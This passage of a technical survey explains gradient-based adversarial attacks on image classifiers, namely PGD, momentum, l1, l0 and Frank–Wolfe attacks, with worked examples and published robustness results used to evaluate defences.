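| 5 | (1, −0.75) | (1.75, −0.8) | 1.6 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | (2, −0.8) | 1.8 |

After one step, the slope along b has changed sign, so b starts to fall. From the fifth step on, the projection holds a at 1 while b continues to fall. The attack reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 1.8, the highest in the square.

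However, the result depends on the starting point. From (−0.5, 0.9) the gradient is (0.1, 0.7), and a step of 0.25 followed by clipping leads to (−0.25, 1). The gradient there is (0, 0.45), which points straight out of the square along b, so the attack stops with a loss of 0.2. No nearby point in the square has a higher loss, and smaller steps would not help.

A new random start usually would. For very small sign steps, the starting points that lead to a loss of 0.2 form a triangle covering 18% of the square, so two independent random starts both fail about 3% of the time, and three all fail about 0.6% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding percentages for a deep network, so the number of restarts depends on judgement and computing budget.

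### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the iterative form of FGSM in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Their basic iterative method starts at x itself, takes sign steps, and clips after each one. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 16, both expressions give 20 steps, four more than needed to reach the edge of the ball.

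They compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the Inception v3 network. Even at the smallest radius, FGSM halved the share of images whose top-ranked label was correct. Raising the radius ε then made little difference until about 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at radii below 48, with finer perturbations that left the images recognisable, but raising the radius further did not make it more effective.

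*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a second paper by the same researchers, reports error rates of 65% under FGSM and 78% under the basic iterative method for one copy of Inception v3 at ε = 16. A third attack took the same small steps to lower the loss for the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and it produced an error rate of 100% to the nearest percent. For many of the images, the ball therefore contained harmful perturbations that the basic iterative method missed. Both iterative attacks took the same number of steps but used different losses, so the number of steps can't explain the difference in error rate.

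Mądry and colleagues kept the sign steps and the clipping but started from a random point in the ball. Most papers that refer to projected gradient descent (PGD) now mean this attack. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss. A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the worst result for the model. Mądry and colleagues did this on a large scale and found that the final losses were very similar, so they argued that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

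For the l∞ ball, the attacker draws a random start by choosing each coordinate independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. For the l2 ball, the attacker picks a random direction and then a length. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a start drawn uniformly from the l2 ball almost always lies very close to the surface, because nearly all of the volume is there. Half of such starts have a length above 0.9997ε.

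The random start can also increase the number of steps the attacker needs. From x, a pixel has to move at most ε to reach either limit, but from a random point it may have to move up to 2ε. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, a total distance of 0.4. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, a third of the coordinates start too far from their target limit to reach it in 40 steps, even if their slopes never change sign. With 100 steps of the same size, every coordinate can cross the whole ball.

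### The step and the projection are separate choices

Textbook projected gradient ascent adds αg to δ, where g is the unnormalized gradient, and then takes the nearest point in the permitted set. Cevher objects to the name PGD for attacks on classifiers, and remarks that practitioners prefer repeated FGSM steps to the textbook method. These attacks still use a Euclidean projection, but their step is steepest ascent in the l∞ norm. Mądry and colleagues say they chose sign steps because these simplify the choice of step size. With a sign step, α is the change in brightness per step, whereas with the raw gradient the same α can give a huge step on one image and a negligible one on another.

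But some combinations of step and projection fail. Suppose the loss is linear with gradient (3, 0.1), and an attacker takes sign steps in an l2 ball but projects by rescaling. Every step adds the same amount to both coordinates, and rescaling keeps their ratio. Starting from zero, the attack reaches (0.707ε, 0.707ε) and stays there, which raises the loss by (3 + 0.1) × 0.707ε = 2.19ε. The best perturbation points along the gradient and raises it by 3.00ε. More steps or restarts don't help, because the attack drifts towards the same point from any start. As with the faulty l1 step, checking the length of δ won't reveal the mistake.

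The reverse combination, l2 steps with clipping to the l∞ ball, is correct but can be slow. The best corner of the cube depends only on the signs of the slopes, and an l2 step has the right signs. With the gradient (3, 0.1) and α = 0.25ε, the first coordinate reaches its limit after five steps and the second after 121. The delay has little effect on the loss in this example because the second slope contributes so little to it. In an image with thousands of shallow slopes, the combined effect could be substantial.

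Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared sign steps with raw gradient steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Each attack took seven steps at ε = 8/255, with clipping after each step. Sign steps gave the stronger attack, leaving 43.19% of the test images correctly classified, compared with 44.54% for raw steps. Sign steps also brought 86.9% of coordinates to the limit, while raw steps brought 59.1%. The lower figure for raw steps fits the slow movement of shallow coordinates in the small example.

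The raw steps looked better early on, with 58.74% accuracy after one step against 65.51% for the sign steps. But Yang and colleagues used the starting point that suited each method best, random for sign steps and zero for raw steps, so the first-step figures don't isolate the effect of the sign.

Raw steps were a weaker attack than sign steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network, dataset and radius, and a stronger one in the other 4. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 network at the larger radius of 16/255, where accuracy was 14.19% under sign steps and 19.11% under raw steps. Most gaps were much smaller. Yang and colleagues had to search for a raw step size on a grid from 1 to at least 30,000, whereas their grid for sign steps covered only 0.2ε to 2ε. This is good evidence for Mądry and colleagues' practical reason for using the sign.

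Yang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of raw steps to clipping, which discards how far a coordinate has moved past the limit. In their alternative, the attacker keeps an unclipped vector u, evaluates the gradient at x + clip(u), and adds α times that gradient to u. This variant lowered accuracy to 42.88% in the seven-step test and matched or beat sign steps in all 19 combinations, though its advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. A possible drawback is that a coordinate of u far outside the limit needs many gradients of the opposite sign before the attacked image changes there.

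They also offer a theorem to explain why large movements help, but it is less convincing than the measurements. It only gives an upper bound on the rise in the loss, for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, so a larger change in δ allows a larger rise but doesn't guarantee one.

### What extra steps and restarts found in 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested networks that they had trained against PGD. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the results were:

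| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

FGSM found errors on 4.4% of the digits and the strongest attack found them on 10.7%, so a tester who relied on FGSM would have missed more than half of the known failures. Longer runs and extra starts each helped, even when combined with the other. The strongest attack used up to 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM used one.

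The CIFAR-10 network, attacked at ε = 8/255 with steps of 2/255, gave a similar picture:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

These figures show how the attacks compared on two networks from 2017, and they are weak evidence of what a good defence or attack achieves now. Even for these two networks, they are only upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy.

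One step is often enough against a network with no defence. FGSM reduced the accuracy of a normally trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, so further steps could lower it very little. Many-step attacks make the most difference on networks that resist FGSM, which are the networks whose robustness researchers most want to measure.

### When the gradient at x is zero

An attacker can also work without the correct label, by looking for the perturbation δ that maximises some measure of the difference between the network's predicted probabilities on the clean input, p(x), and on the attacked one, p(x + δ). Kurakin and colleagues recommend a loss of this type in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and credit it to earlier work by Miyato and others. Leaving out the true label helps in training, because FGSM with the true label can leave a recognisable trace of that label in the image. Their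 network learned to use this trace and classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones.

With such a loss, an attack that starts at x goes nowhere. If the measure is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, its gradient with respect to the network's scores is

p(x + δ) − p(x).

At δ = 0 the two terms are equal and the gradient is zero. Backpropagation multiplies this zero by the network's derivatives, so every entry of the input gradient is also zero. FGSM therefore returns x unchanged, and so does the basic iterative method after any number of steps, even though x is the point in the ball where the loss is lowest.

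The attacker therefore has to start somewhere else, and with sign steps a very small displacement is enough. In a model with two classes and a linear score w·x + b, the input gradient of this loss is w times the change in the probability of the first class. The sign step is α sign(w) if a tiny random displacement raises that probability, and −α sign(w) if the displacement lowers it. Either step has full size because taking the sign discards the gradient's tiny length, whereas a raw gradient step would also be tiny.

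TRADES, a training method that penalises the difference between clean and attacked predictions, starts its inner attack from x plus a little random noise because the slope of this loss is zero at x. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and others developed, uses the next term in the expansion. Near x, the loss is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient at a small displacement d is approximately Hd. Normalising that vector, using it as the next d and repeating the calculation is the power method, a standard way to find the direction in which H is largest. For a small l2 ball, this is the best direction of attack.

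### Momentum

The basic iterative method uses only the latest gradient. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total v of past gradients and take the sign of that:

v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α sign(v).

The decay factor μ controls how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and at μ = 1 all earlier gradients count equally. Gradients vary in size from step to step, so dividing by ‖g‖₁ keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. For an l2 attack, the step becomes αv/‖v‖₂.

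With momentum, the attack succeeds from the start that failed in the two-variable example. At (−0.5, 0.9) the slope along a is small but positive, so the entry of v for a becomes positive. When the attack reaches the edge at (−0.25, 1), the current slope along a is zero, but that entry is still positive, so a keeps rising. Once a has passed 0.2, the slope along b is negative, and after a few more steps b reverses direction. With μ = 1 and steps of 0.25, the attack reaches (1, −1) after 13 steps. However, momentum slows the attack from a good start such as the origin, where b reverses direction one step later than before and the attack needs eight steps instead of six.

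Dong and colleagues set α = ε/K, so that K steps can never leave the ball and the attacker needs no projection. But with this step size, a coordinate that moves in the wrong direction even once can no longer reach its limit. In the two-variable example without momentum, four steps of 0.25 end at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 1.4. Even with very many, correspondingly smaller steps, the attack ends near (1, −0.6) with a loss of about 1.48.

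### Why a stronger attack can transfer less well

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can create adversarial examples using a different network and hope that they transfer to the target. Many small steps almost always do more damage than one large step to the network that supplies the gradients, but several early experiments found that the resulting examples transfer less well.

Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 with four Inception networks at ε = 16. Among images that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled a second copy with different initial weights, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative attack on the least likely label. Part of this gap comes from counting only images that fooled the first copy. FGSM produces fewer of these, and they are probably the easy ones, which are more likely to fool any network.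 Across all images, the error rates on the second copy were 52%, 51% and 32%. Across all pairs of different networks, FGSM led the basic iterative method by 1 to 10 percentage points.

They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the source network, but they didn't test this explanation. It is plausible because a single gradient at x reflects the general slope of the loss, which similar networks share, while later steps follow bends in the loss that may exist in only one network.

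Dong and colleagues found a larger gap on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that their networks classified correctly without an attack. They used ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the share of images misclassified when Inception v3 supplied the gradients:

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
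| Basic iterative method | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| With momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the basic iterative method kept its full strength on the source network and roughly doubled its transfer rate. Dong and colleagues attribute this to steadier directions, which help the attack avoid peaks that exist in only one network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that their method won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest.

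The size of the perturbation may explain part of the difference. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full ε. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel whose slope keeps changing sign ends up close to its original value, so the perturbation is shorter in l2 even though its l∞ limit is the same. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum makes the perturbation longer in l2 and that this may help it transfer. A comparison at equal l2 length would separate the two explanations.

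A single step does not always transfer better than many. The basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than FGSM did when the gradients came from Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2. Its advantage was clearer when Dong and colleagues attacked the averaged scores of three networks and tested the results on a fourth. Depending on which network they held out, FGSM succeeded on 36% to 46% of images, the basic iterative method on 44% to 72%, and the momentum method on 70% to 88%. This supports the overfitting explanation, since a peak shared by three networks is more likely to exist in a fourth. In l2, however, the basic iterative method still transferred less well than the single step in several of their ensemble tests.

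FGSM also had no clear advantage in transferring between adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with images made on an independently trained copy, and its accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under seven-step PGD. With images made on a normally trained copy, accuracy was near 86% under both attacks, close to the 87.3% without an attack.

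A random start can also hurt transfer. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a one-step attack preceded by a small random perturbation transferred much less often than the same attack without it. The noise took up half of the radius, leaving half for the gradient step.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) extends the momentum method by also accumulating gradients at points sampled along the previous direction. Combined with several source networks and random changes to the input, the method reached an average success rate above 94% on ImageNet networks the attacker could not see.

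How the attacker treats the gradient's magnitude also affects transfer. Yang and colleagues used ten-step attacks at ε = 8/255 to make images on a normally trained ResNet-50, then tested them on other networks. The images fooled a normally trained DenseNet-121 in 54.5% of cases with sign steps, 24.3% with clipped raw steps, and 59.4% with the unclipped variant, although the unclipped variant was slightly weaker than sign steps on the ResNet-50 itself. Against three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the three methods' success rates were within one percentage point of each other.

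## Attacks bounded in the l1 norm when pixels also have limits

PGD works well under an l∞ or l2 limit with the right step and projection. Under an l1 limit, the same method gives a weak attack, mainly because of the box constraint, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. At the l∞ radius of 8/255, the box affects only pixels within 8/255 of an end of their range. A common l1 radius for CIFAR-10 is 12, but no pixel can move by more than 1. Every corner of the l1 ball therefore lies far outside the set of valid images, and the steepest ascent step always points toward a corner.

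### One pixel at a time

This example reuses the gradient from the four-norm table, (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0), with an exactly linear loss, an l1 radius of 1 and pixel values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). The steepest ascent step would increase the loss by 0.6 by raising the first pixel by 1, but that pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its maximum of 1. Clipping reduces the increase in loss to 0.06 and leaves nine-tenths of the l1 radius unused.

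Smaller steps don't help. With steps of 0.25, the first step takes the first pixel to its limit. The gradient doesn't change, so every later step raises the same pixel again and clipping undoes it. In a real network the gradient does change between steps, but the attack switches to another pixel only if that pixel's slope becomes steeper than the first's.

The attacker can skip pixels that have reached their limit, but progress is still slow. Using the full l1 radius of 12 requires changing at least 12 coordinates, or about 24 if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attack that changes one coordinate per step needs dozens of steps just to reach the edge of the ball.

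### Changing a fraction of the pixels

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, wanted an l1 attack fast enough to use during training. Their sparse l1 descent attack, SLIDE, selects a fixed fraction of the coordinates with the largest |g_i|. If it selects k coordinates and the step has l1 size α, it moves each one by α/k in the direction of the sign of g_i. SLIDE skips any pixel that is already at its limit if the gradient points past that limit, and it projects back onto the l1 ball after each step.

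Without the box, this step gains less than the one-coordinate step, because its gain is α times the average of the k steepest slopes instead of α times the steepest. In the example, with k = 2 and α = 1, the step is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and gains 0.45. With the box, this step gains more than the one-coordinate step. Clipping reduces it to (0.1, −0.5, 0, 0), which gains 0.21, while the clipped one-coordinate step gains 0.06.

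Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE beat one-coordinate descent and a Frank–Wolfe attack, which moves partway towards the best corner of the ball at each step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), by Maini, Wong and Kolter, also uses an l1 step that changes several coordinates at once.

SLIDE's weakness is that the user has to choose what fraction of the coordinates to change. The default on CIFAR-10 is 1%, or 31 of the 3,072 coordinates. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein tried five fractions on twelve networks, and 1% gave the strongest attack on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A bad choice can make the attack much weaker. One network trained for l∞ robustness kept 14.2% accuracy when SLIDE changed 1% of the coordinates, but 59.4% when it changed 10%.

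### The steepest step inside both limits

Croce and Hein derived the number of coordinates instead of guessing it. The attacker's linear problem now has two constraints:

maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Each unit of change to pixel i gains |g_i|, however far the pixel has already moved. The attacker should therefore change the steepest pixel until it reaches its limit, then the next steepest, and so on until the allowance runs out. (The printed proposition orders the slopes from smallest to largest, but its proof has the right order.) In the example, the first pixel uses 0.1 of the allowance and the second uses 0.5, which leaves 0.4 for the third. The resulting step, (0.1, −0.5, 0.4, 0), gains 0.25, the most any valid perturbation can.

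This step moves every pixel it changes to black or full brightness, except perhaps the last one. If pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average distance to either limit is one half, so a radius of 12 should be enough to change about 24 pixels. The exact expectation is about 24.7, close to the 31 that SLIDE changes by default. Real images have many pixels near the ends of the range, so the best number of pixels to change varies with the image and the gradient.

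### Why projecting and then clipping falls short

Earlier l1 attacks projected the perturbation onto the l1 ball and then clipped the image to the valid pixel range. This order is harmless under an l∞ limit, but under an l1 limit it leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused.

Let v be the perturbation after a step, and let r_i be the room pixel i has in the direction of v_i. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is

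δ_i = sign(v_i) · min(r_i, max(0, |v_i| − λ)).

If the perturbation fits in the l1 ball with λ = 0, the attacker uses that value. Otherwise, the attacker chooses the λ that makes the l1 norm exactly ε. The norm decreases as λ grows, so the attacker can find λ by sorting the coordinates. This takes about n log n operations, which is no slower than without the pixel limits.

Projection onto the ball alone uses the same formula without r_i. Because it ignores the limits, it counts change that clipping will later remove, and it picks a λ that is too large. Suppose a step takes the perturbation in the example to (0.9, −0.5, 0.6, 0):

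| Method | λ | Result | l1 norm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | 0.333 | (0.1, −0.167, 0.267, 0) | 0.533 | 0.137 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | 0.067 | (0.033, −0.433, 0.533, 0) | 1 | 0.203 |
| Project onto both limits together | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.4, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.23 |

Clipping first does keep the full allowance, but it shrinks the first pixel's change even though that pixel was already at its limit.

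Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never has a smaller l1 norm than the result of projecting and then clipping. In their simulations at a radius of 12, steps that changed fewer than 50 coordinates, as SLIDE's do, ended far inside the ball after projecting and clipping, but on its surface after the exact projection. On the two networks where they compared the two methods, the exact projection strengthened almost every attack, including SLIDE.

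### How l1-APGD adapts

Croce and Hein used these results to build l1-APGD, an l1 version of their adaptive PGD for l2 and l∞. It keeps SLIDE's equal-sized changes and adjusts how many coordinates move. It doesn't take the exact steepest step because changing only about 25 coordinates at a time would be slow with a budget of 100 steps.

The first step changes 20% of the coordinates and has size ε. On CIFAR-10 at radius 12, that means 614 coordinates moving by about 0.02 each. The projection subtracts λ from every change and sets the smallest ones to zero, so the perturbation becomes sparser as the attack goes on. After every 4% of the steps, the attack updates two settings:

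- The number of coordinates to move becomes two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far.
- If that number has fallen by more than 5% since the last update, the step size goes back to ε and the attack restarts from the best point. If it hasn't, the step size shrinks by a factor of 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10.

The steps therefore stay large while the perturbation is still getting sparser. Towards the end, each step changes about 2ε coordinates on average, as the theory predicts, although the algorithm does not enforce that number.

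A second version starts with larger balls. It spends the first 30% of its steps at radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, projecting onto the smaller set each time the radius drops. The most harmful points tend to lie on thin edges of the ball of radius ε, where they are hard to reach from within, but they are in the interior of the larger balls.

### How far earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness

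Croce and Hein ran their main tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 12. Of their twelve networks, five had been trained for robustness in l∞, three in l2 and three in several norms. They trained the twelfth themselves with l1-APGD. With 100 steps, l1-APGD was the strongest attack on eleven networks, where it left accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower than SLIDE did. On the remaining network, whose gradients are misleading, l1-APGD left accuracy at 41.4%, while a random search that uses no gradients left it at 20.2%.

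The l1 version of their AutoAttack suite combines l1-APGD with two other attacks, one of which is that random search. For five of the networks, Croce and Hein could compare its results with the l1 accuracy in the original papers:

| Network | Originally reported | SLIDE, 10 restarts | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several norms, average loss | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Several norms, worst loss at each step | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
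| Several norms, learned noise | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Contrastive learning, first network | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Contrastive learning, second network | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% |

The first two are the networks of Maini and colleagues. For the three networks trained on several norms, the original figures were too high by 3 to 7 points. For the two built with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, they were too high by 66 and 52 points. But the box explains little of those two large errors, because SLIDE, with its approximate projection, already brings the networks below 20%. The original tests must have used much weaker attacks. The 81.2% should also have looked suspicious, since this network's accuracy without any attack is 81.9%. (Croce and Hein had to retrain it because the original weights weren't available.)

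Croce and Hein's own network kept 60.3% accuracy under the suite, the highest of the twelve. The same training failed with ten-step SLIDE instead of l1-APGD. Partway through, accuracy under a 100-step l1-APGD attack fell to nearly zero, while the network still resisted SLIDE. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations are all about equally sparse, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that sparsity.

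Their network's robust accuracy is slightly lower than 60.3%. It fell to 59.7% in the worst case over five older attacks, and to 59.9% under one of them alone. The gap is small, but it is a reason to test a network with attacks it wasn't trained on.

### The elastic-net attack on Mądry's network

Training for l∞ gives little protection in l1. One of the l∞ networks scored 88.7% on clean images and 4.9% under l1-AutoAttack at radius 12. An early sign of this came from Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. Mądry's laboratory had set a public challenge to break its adversarially trained MNIST network with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and used the elastic-net attack, which looks for a small perturbation instead of filling a ball. For a target label t, it minimises

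c·f(x + δ, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

subject to the box constraint. The function f stops falling once the score for t exceeds every other score by a margin κ. A higher κ gives a larger perturbation that is more likely to fool other networks. Setting β = 0 removes the l1 term and gives Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

They made the perturbations on three undefended networks and tested them on Mądry's, using 1,000 digits. When any wrong label counted as a success, the results were:

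| Attack | Success | Average l1 norm | Average l2 norm | Average l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Without the l1 term, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

These results do not contradict Mądry's l∞ claim, because the perturbations have l∞ norms far above 0.3. As with l2, the l∞ guarantee covers l1 perturbations only up to the same radius, 0.3, which is far below an l1 norm of 34.

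Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the distance used. The elastic-net images at κ = 30 are further from the originals than the PGD images at ε = 0.8 in l∞, but about eight times closer in l1. Sharma and Chen argue that l1 and l2 match visible distortion better, and the difference is easy to see in the digits they print. But they ran no test with human viewers, and l1 and l2 are the distances their attack minimises. PGD at 0.8 is also a poor comparison, since an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

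We also can't tell from the average norms how many digits the network classifies correctly at a fixed l1 radius. Tramèr and Boneh used an l1 radius of 10 on MNIST, which is about half the average norm even at κ = 10. An attack that used the defended network's own gradients might have needed much smaller perturbations.

### l1 attacks in 2026

The 2021 suite still seems to be the best choice for l1, though the recent evidence is limited. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran it at radius 4 on 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified correctly. The suite fooled the network on 98.5% of them, compared with 96.2% for a single run of l1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

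In their larger comparison of single attacks, l1-APGD beat FMN on all four CIFAR networks but lost to it on both ImageNet networks. On a vision transformer at radius 20, FMN succeeded on 76.0% of images, SLIDE on 71.1% and l1-APGD on 63.5%.

In another experiment on that transformer, they capped the change to any single coordinate at 32/255, and the success rate of l1-APGD rose from 63.5% to 78.75%. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed successful perturbations that were available to it. On large images, a tester should therefore run several l1 attacks, or at least several restarts.

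The caps also showed that l1 attacks on undefended networks don't depend on drastic changes to a few pixels. In all 18 combinations of attack and network, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or tighter. Against two networks trained for l∞ robustness, however, l1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success rate under every cap, even 64/255. This makes sense if l∞ training protects networks against small changes spread over the image but leaves them vulnerable to concentrated ones.

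The attacker has to enforce the cap during the attack for the same reason that the projection has to include the box. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images when the projection included the cap, but on only 3.8% when Shirian and colleagues instead clipped the finished perturbation to the cap.

### Limiting the number of changed pixels

An l1 limit encourages sparse perturbations but doesn't directly limit how many pixels change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares l1-APGD with a Frank–Wolfe attack at p = 1.01. The perturbations from l1-APGD are sparser by one measure, but on most networks they change more coordinates than those from the Frank–Wolfe attack.

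An l0 attack directly limits the number of changed pixels to k, usually counting all three colour channels as one pixel. Each changed pixel may take any valid colour. Despite the notation, l0 isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the number of pixels it affects. The set of allowed perturbations isn't convex either. When k = 1, for example, the midpoint between two perturbations that change different pixels changes two pixels, which exceeds the limit.

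The linearised problem is still easy to solve. The attacker calculates the gain from moving every channel of each pixel to the limit indicated by its slope, then changes the k pixels with the largest gains. However, moving a pixel from one end of its range to the other is a large change, and the linear prediction often fails over that distance.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this failure by changing single pixels partway through an attack and comparing the real effect with the predicted one. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained for l∞ or l2 robustness, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The signs of the slopes were more useful. Of a pixel's eight extreme colours, the one given by the signs was the most harmful in 26% to 36% of cases on the CIFAR-10 networks, against 12.5% for a random guess.

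The attack proposed there, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient only to propose changes. It starts with k random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for others drawn at random, with the draw weighted by the gradient, and gives the new pixels colours based on the gradient's signs. It keeps the swap only if the network's margin for the correct label falls. When the researchers made it accept every swap, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

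GRS is the strongest single l0 attack in this comparison, though its own developers ran the tests. They compared it with sparse-AutoAttack, a suite of two gradient attacks and a random search, in 18 main settings. GRS was significantly stronger in eight, significantly weaker in one and about equal in the other nine, while using less than half of the suite's maximum computation. When it could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, it cut the accuracy of the nine robust networks to between 3.1% and 11.8%.

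Some attacks replace the count of changed pixels with a smooth function so that ordinary gradient methods apply. One of them, σ-zero, reduced the accuracy of the same nine networks to between 19% and 37%. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also smooths the count and can limit how many groups of pixels change, but the GRS tests don't include it.

Two networks trained specifically against sparse attacks were much more robust, with 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy under GRS. The second network's accuracy was 61.3% under sparse-AutoAttack, and 56.3% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded.

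## Perturbation sets other than l_p balls

The reasoning behind FGSM and PGD doesn't require the perturbation set to be an l_p ball. For a general set S, the attacker needs at least one of two operations:

- **Linear maximisation:** given a gradient g, find the member s of S with the largest g·s.
- **Projection:** find the nearest point in S, as PGD does when a step leaves the set.

FGSM is a single linear maximisation over the l∞ ball. Linear maximisation and projection each take one line of code for the l∞ and l2 balls, but for other sets one may require much less computation than the other.

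### The Frank–Wolfe method

The Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, uses only linear maximisation. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at x + δ, finds the best s for that gradient, and moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − η)δ + ηs, with η between 0 and 1.

If S is convex, the new δ stays in S because it lies on the line segment between two members of S, so the attacker never has to project. A limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't give a convex set, so the new δ can exceed that limit. On an l∞ ball, one step from δ = 0 with η = 1 is FGSM.

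Take the loss a + 0.2b − ab from the PGD example, on the same square with both entries between −1 and 1, and let η = 0.5:

| Step | Point | Gradient at that point | Best corner s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, −1) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −1) | 0.8875 |

Later steps also move toward (1, −1), and each one halves the remaining distance. After six steps the loss is 1.73, while six sign steps of 0.25 reached the corner, where the loss is 1.8.

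The averaging also limits how complicated the perturbation can become. *SAIF* (2022) describes the l1 ball by its 2n corners, each of which changes a single coordinate. After k steps from zero, the perturbation is a mixture of at most k corners, so it changes at most k coordinates.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, added momentum to this update. On an l∞ ball, their attack shrinks δ by the factor 1 − η and then takes a sign step of size ηε. They tested it on undefended networks with 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.05, aiming for one particular wrong label per image:

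| Attack | MNIST success | Steps | Average l∞ size | ImageNet success | Steps | Average l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| Momentum method | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

All three iterative attacks always succeeded, so they can't be ranked by success rate. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller perturbations to the shrinking, which keeps pulling the image back towards the original, but small steps could also explain them. Starting from zero, k steps with a constant η change a pixel by at most ε(1 − (1 − η)^k). With η = 0.1, five steps at the ImageNet radius change it by at most 0.020, close to the measured 0.019. PGD with a smaller radius might have succeeded with equally small perturbations.

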